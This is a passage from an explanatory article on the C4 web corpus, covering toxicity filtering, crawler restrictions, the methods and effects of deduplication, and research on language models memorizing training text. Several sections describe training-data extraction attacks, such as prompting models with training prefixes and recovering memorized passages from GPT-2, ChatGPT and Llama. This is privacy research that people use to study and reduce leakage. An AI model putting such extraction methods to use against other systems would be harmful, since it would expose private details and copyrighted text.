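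| Remove the lowest-quality text | 90.6% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |

Removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognizing it and at answering unrelated questions. Having less text may explain some of that loss, but it can't explain all of it, because the quality filter also removed text and improved the answers. The quality filter made the models more toxic, too, perhaps because its classifier rates books highly, and books contain a lot of profanity and sex.

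The small differences in the table should be read with some caution because the group lacked the resources to repeat its training runs. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, and they differ by 1.9 points on one test of recognizing toxic text. The changes in toxic output are much larger than that.

The blocklist removed 21.4% of the text, close to the 21% in the audit's table. The classifier with a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output almost as much while removing only 14%. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed slightly more text than the blocklist and reduced toxic output considerably more. This supports the audit's advice on practical grounds, because a classifier can make a model less toxic than a word list can. But the comparison favours the classifier, since the researchers used Perspective both to filter the text and to judge how toxic the models'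 writing was.

These experiments don't address the audit's main objection, which was about whose writing is removed. The group didn't count removals by dialect or identity, and it acknowledges that Perspective wrongly marks some neutral text as toxic. A classifier could therefore remove much of the same writing as the blocklist. *A Pretrainer's Guide* also summarizes the audit as advice against filtering, although Dodge and colleagues advised only against blocklists. The guide recommends prioritizing a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, and it points to later methods for limiting toxic output.

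The paper's list of contributions links Lee especially to the experiments on the age of the text, for which the group built versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each year between the pretraining text and the test material lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test. Fine-tuning on text from the right year didn't make up for old pretraining text. The original C4 dates from 2019, so it has the same problem with recent material.

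### Crawling restrictions and C4's present use

Many of the websites in C4 now restrict crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI. The sites usually do this through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and restrictions rose quickly afterwards.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced crawling restrictions on 14,000 web domains used in C4 and two newer corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a site as restricted if it completely barred at least one of a group of crawlers, which included those run by AI companies, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. By April 2024, restricted sites accounted for about 5% of C4's tokens, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among C4's 2,000 largest sources, the figure was over 28%.

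A site that bars OpenAI may still allow Common Crawl. Among those 2,000 sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, while sites with 13.3% of them barred Common Crawl. Anyone rebuilding C4 from a new crawl would therefore lose less than the 28% figure suggests, though much of the loss would come from news sites.

Terms of service are stricter. The paper's headline figure is that 45% of C4 now comes from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use. Its detailed table gives 43.2%, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true share could be from 28% to 58%.

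Restrictions that sites add later do not remove anything from C4. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) explains that Common Crawl obeys a site's restrictions only at the time of the crawl, so older copies remain in the archive after a site adds restrictions. Developers can apply today's restrictions to old text themselves. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers did this with FineWeb-Edu, a newer corpus of educational web pages. The filtering reduced the corpus from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, or by about 8%.

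*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports a higher figure for the same corpus, with over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 coming from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Its sample came only from the million most visited websites, and popular sites block crawlers more often, which probably explains most of the difference.

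Site owners don't always choose the restrictions on their sites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out of AI training, depending on the country. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies produced 15% to 78% of those opt-outs.

C4 is still well known, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list it with RefinedWeb and FineWeb among the filtered versions of Common Crawl that developers rely on. Most companies keep their training data secret, so it is impossible to say how many current models include it. C4 is now small compared with FineWeb-Edu, which draws on many years of crawls and has about 30 times as many tokens, though the two counts use different tokenizers. Hugging Face selected pages for FineWeb-Edu with a classifier that scores educational value, and reported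 in 2024 that models trained on FineWeb-Edu beat those trained on any other open web corpus on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. C4 is therefore an unlikely choice as the main training text for a large new model, but it remains useful for research because it is public, its filtering rules are known and other people have already examined it closely.

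## Removing duplicates from C4 and measuring memorization

The earliest memorization study on Lee's website is about GPT-2 and its training data, not C4. Twelve researchers, including Lee, Roberts and Raffel, published it in December 2020. At the time, many people assumed that large language models would not leak their training text because the models didn't seem to be overfitting. They were trained on huge datasets for only a few passes, and they predicted new text almost as well as their training text.

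In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can memorize some training passages even when its average loss is about the same on training text and new text. They collected 600,000 samples of GPT-2's output, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 of them contained text from the training data. Most of this was material such as news, error logs and licences, but 16 samples contained private individuals' contact details. The group checked only a small part of the output, so 604 is a minimum.

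The study also linked memorization to repetition. One page in GPT-2's training data listed the same Reddit links repeatedly. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times on that page, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Removing duplicate pages would not have removed these copies, because they were all on one page. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended more careful deduplication, and Lee's paper on that subject followed in July 2021.

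### The link with T5

In her website biography, Lee mentions both T5 and methods of reducing memorization but doesn't connect them. Her talk slides, *Memorization in Language Models* (2022), include the lines "It ultimately comes down to the data" and "T5 serves as the base for a lot of research", but don't connect the two either.

Shared people, data and code suggest a link between T5 and the later memorization research. The T5 team had suspected memorization in its repetition experiment. Raffel later helped to propose the GPT-2 study and define memorization for it, Roberts ran some of the preliminary investigations, and Lee worked on the figures and the writing. The GPT-2 group also cleaned some of its web text using the T5 team's method, which the group described as deleting repeats line by line. For the 2021 paper, Lee and her coauthors used C4 and the T5 codebase, and they thanked Roberts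 and Sharan Narang, another T5 author.

T5 clearly gave Lee much of what she needed for this research, but it is less certain that it gave her the idea. She had published on hallucinations in machine translation in 2018, so her interest in how models fail is older than T5. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both memorization papers, had published on memorization in 2019, and his influence is at least as plausible a source of the idea.

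### Finding exact repeats

Lee and colleagues looked for duplicates in C4 and three other datasets: RealNews (news articles from Common Crawl), Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) and LM1B (single sentences from news commentary). Lee and Daphne Ippolito were equal first authors. Lee trained the models, built and ran the pipelines for evaluation and text generation, and contributed heavily to the writing, analysis and project management. Ippolito ran the search for near-duplicates, using code by Andrew Nystrom, and prepared the prompts and evaluation data. Carlini wrote the program for finding exact repeats and ran those experiments.

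Comparing every page in C4 with every other page would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons (360 million squared, divided by 2). Carlini's program avoids this with a suffix array, an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. The word "banana" has six endings, one starting at each letter:

| Starting position | Ending, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
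| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", at positions 4 and 2, which are next to each other in the array. The same is true of "na", at positions 5 and 3. Alphabetical order groups endings that start with the same letters, as a dictionary puts "banana" near "band".

For C4, the program joins all the pages into one sequence and sorts its endings into an array. If a 50-token passage occurs more than once, the endings that begin with it are next to each other in the array, so the program only needs to compare each entry with the next one. Building the array for C4 took under 12 hours on one 96-core machine, and removing the repeats took less than another hour.

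Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, but when the researchers read a sample of 25-token matches, they found no accidental ones. They doubled that length for safety and set the minimum at 50 tokens.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact matching has trouble with pages that a computer has generated from a template. C4 contains an advert for flights from Halifax to Basel, and another for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, with nearly the same wording around different places and dates. To find such pairs, the researchers treated each page as a set of five-word runs and used Jaccard similarity, the share of all the runs in two pages that occur in both:

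J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two 200-word pages differ in four widely separated words. Each page has 196 five-word runs, and each changed word affects five of them. The pages share 176 runs, and each has 20 of its own, so their similarity is 176/216, or about 0.81. Short texts are harder to match. Two 12-word sentences that differ in one word near the middle share only 3 of their 13 distinct runs, a similarity of about 0.23.

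Calculating the Jaccard similarity, s, for every pair of pages would still take too long, so the program first uses a technique called MinHash to estimate which pairs are worth checking. MinHash turns each run into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest number for each page. In the 200-word example, each of the 216 runs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two pages have the same minimum only if that run is one of the 176 they share. The chance that their minimums match is therefore s.

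The program repeats this with 9,000 different hash functions and divides the results into 450 groups of 20. Two pages become a candidate pair if all 20 minimums match in at least one group. The chance that all 20 match in a given group is s^20, so the chance that this happens in at least one group is 1 − (1 − s^20)^450.

| Similarity (s) | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
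| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | Almost 1 |

The steep rise between 0.6 and 0.8 keeps most dissimilar pairs out of the slower checks while letting most real duplicates through. For each candidate pair, the program calculates the true Jaccard similarity. If that is above 0.8, it also calculates the edit similarity. It does this by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1. The two 200-word pages need four substitutions, so their edit similarity is 1 − 4/200, or 0.98. Pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8 count as duplicates. The program links them into clusters and keeps one page from each.

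### The duplicates in C4

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. Of the pages that the near-duplicate search removed from C4, 77% also contained an exact 50-token repeat.

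One 61-word passage about wedding ideas appeared 61,036 times. It begins in the middle of one sentence and ends at the close of the next. The start of the first sentence probably varied from page to page, in which case C4's original deduplication step would have missed the passage, whether it compared whole lines or three-sentence spans. The step also missed the flight adverts, because their cities and dates differed.

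### What deduplication changed

Lee and colleagues trained three decoder-only models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model then generated 100,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token string that appears verbatim in the training data.

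| Training text | Memorized tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, removing near-duplicates cut memorized output by a factor of 10, and removing exact repeats cut it by a factor of 14. After two passes the factors were about 6 and 9, so the paper's headline figure of a tenfold reduction fits the first pass better. The test also favors the exact method, which targets the same 50-token matches that the test counts. It could miss memorization in a model that reproduced a whole flight advert but kept changing the cities.

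The models copied much more training text when prompted. When the researchers gave the original model the first 32 tokens of a training page that had duplicates, it continued with a close copy of the real text over 40% of the time. Models trained on deduplicated data did this less often, but they too copied duplicated pages more than unique ones.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* provides more modest evidence for the claim about quality in its title. On C4 pages held back from training, the three models had similar perplexity, except on pages with near-duplicates in the training data. The model trained on the original C4 did better on those pages because it had already seen nearly the same text. On Wikipedia, the large model trained without exact repeats improved by almost 3 points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point. These results suggest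 that deduplication did not harm perplexity and sometimes improved it. Training without near-duplicates also took slightly less time, 126 hours instead of 131.

Duplicates can also distort test scores, much like the benchmark contamination in C4. About 4.6% of C4's validation pages had a near-duplicate in the training data. Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on the others.

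Lee and colleagues didn't distinguish between harmful and harmless memorization. They counted a phone number, a stock phrase and a famous quotation the same way, and much of the memorized text they saw was innocuous. Lee's slides show four memorized passages that appeared between 6 and 5,497 times in the training data, including adverts for holiday lodges and a rent-to-own website.

The paper reports "no observed disadvantages" to deduplication, but acknowledges that it didn't investigate the negative consequences. It does suggest some. Credits and attributions often repeat across pages, so deleting repeated strings could remove an author's name and leave the work. Some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, depend on memorization. Deduplication also doesn't remove a password or medical record that appears only once.

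By the end of 2022, deduplication was common. Lee quoted the developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, who found that nearly every larger model they knew of either used some form of it or came with too little information to tell. Her paper was not solely responsible for this, since it notes that the makers of PanGu-α, a large Chinese model, had already used MinHash.

### Measuring memorization across models

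The studies of GPT-2 and C4 had shown that models memorize training data and that repetition makes this worse. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much memorization depends on repetition, model size and prompt length. The six authors are listed alphabetically, and Lee's website marks them all as equal contributors.

They used a stricter definition. A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data and always choosing the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. In most of the tests, the model had to produce 50 tokens without a mistake.

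The main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. The researchers chose test passages so that heavily repeated ones were as well represented as rare ones. On this sample:

- A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- The share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of repeats.
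- The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

To check that the models weren't just good at guessing, the group gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

These percentages are much higher than they would be for typical text, because the sample was full of duplicates. From randomly chosen passages, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes of text.

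T5 fills gaps in text, so it needed a different test. The researchers removed 15% of the tokens from a C4 passage and called the passage memorized if T5 restored all of them. For a 200-token passage, T5 had to recover 30 tokens from the other 170. Larger T5 models memorized more, but the rates were low. A 3-billion-parameter T5 memorized 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size memorized 53.6%. This fits the suggestion that random gaps helped T5 tolerate repeated data, although the two models also had different training data and tests.

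Repetition had a less regular effect on T5. It predicted passages that occurred 138 to 158 times more easily than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The researchers found that many passages in the lower range were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict however often it occurs.

They also tested the three models Lee had trained for the 2021 paper. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without exact repeats memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of those repeated more often. Memorization was especially high for passages with at least 408 copies.

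This is probably because both methods miss some copies. If a template has a new place name every 40 tokens, no two versions share an exact 50-token string. If a repeated paragraph appears in long pages that otherwise differ, the pages' Jaccard similarity is too low for the near-duplicate search to catch them. When a passage has thousands of copies, a model may still learn it even if only a small share of them remain.

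### Findings since 2022

Lee's later work deals largely with memorization that these tests miss, partly because they require an exact match. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocks every exact copy of training text, but the model still produced memorized information in slightly altered form. Lee's 2026 study with Cooper, Lemley and colleagues addresses the same problem by examining near-verbatim extraction.

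Another weakness is that the 2022 definition allows the model only one attempt and gives a yes-or-no answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2025), by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues including Lee, instead estimates the probability that a model will produce a passage at least once over many attempts. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing in any one reply has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replies (1 − 0.99^100), yet the older test may well classify it as not memorized.

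In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues found that when developers remove some people's details from the training data, a model may memorize other people's instead. Details that appear later in training can also cause a model to reproduce similar-looking ones it saw earlier, which accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments.

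Memorization also occurs in large commercial models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Lee and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT for about $200. In 2025 Lee shared a post about that year's *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The paper reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of some books, including a Harry Potter novel.

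*Hubble* (2025), by another group, tested how repetition affects memorization by training pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text included planted book passages, biographies and test questions. Because it controlled the number of copies, it provides stronger evidence about cause than a search for natural duplicates can. It found that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appears once is safer in a large corpus than in a small one, so adding other text can reduce the risk, as can removing copies.

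It is harder to establish whether a model can memorize text that appears only once in its training data. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on deduplicated data. Most of what the models memorized was repeated text, but they also memorized many complex passages that they had apparently seen only once. Some of these passages seemed forgotten at one stage of training and came back later, although the models hadn't seen them again.

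Some of those passages may have had near-duplicates. One example in the paper is an automatic reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The model produced several differently worded versions of it, as if it had been trained on more than one. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without passages that shared a 30-token string with other training text, but that check can miss reworded copies, as the exact search did in C4.

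The legal argument now depends partly on how people describe these results. ICLE's *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026), a policy brief from a law and economics research centre, argues that memorization is rare relative to the size of modern corpora and concentrated in simple or highly duplicated text, so regulators shouldn't treat a model like a database of personal records. The research supports that description of memorization on average, but is less reassuring for a person whose details are among the exceptions, or for a writer whose book many websites have copied.
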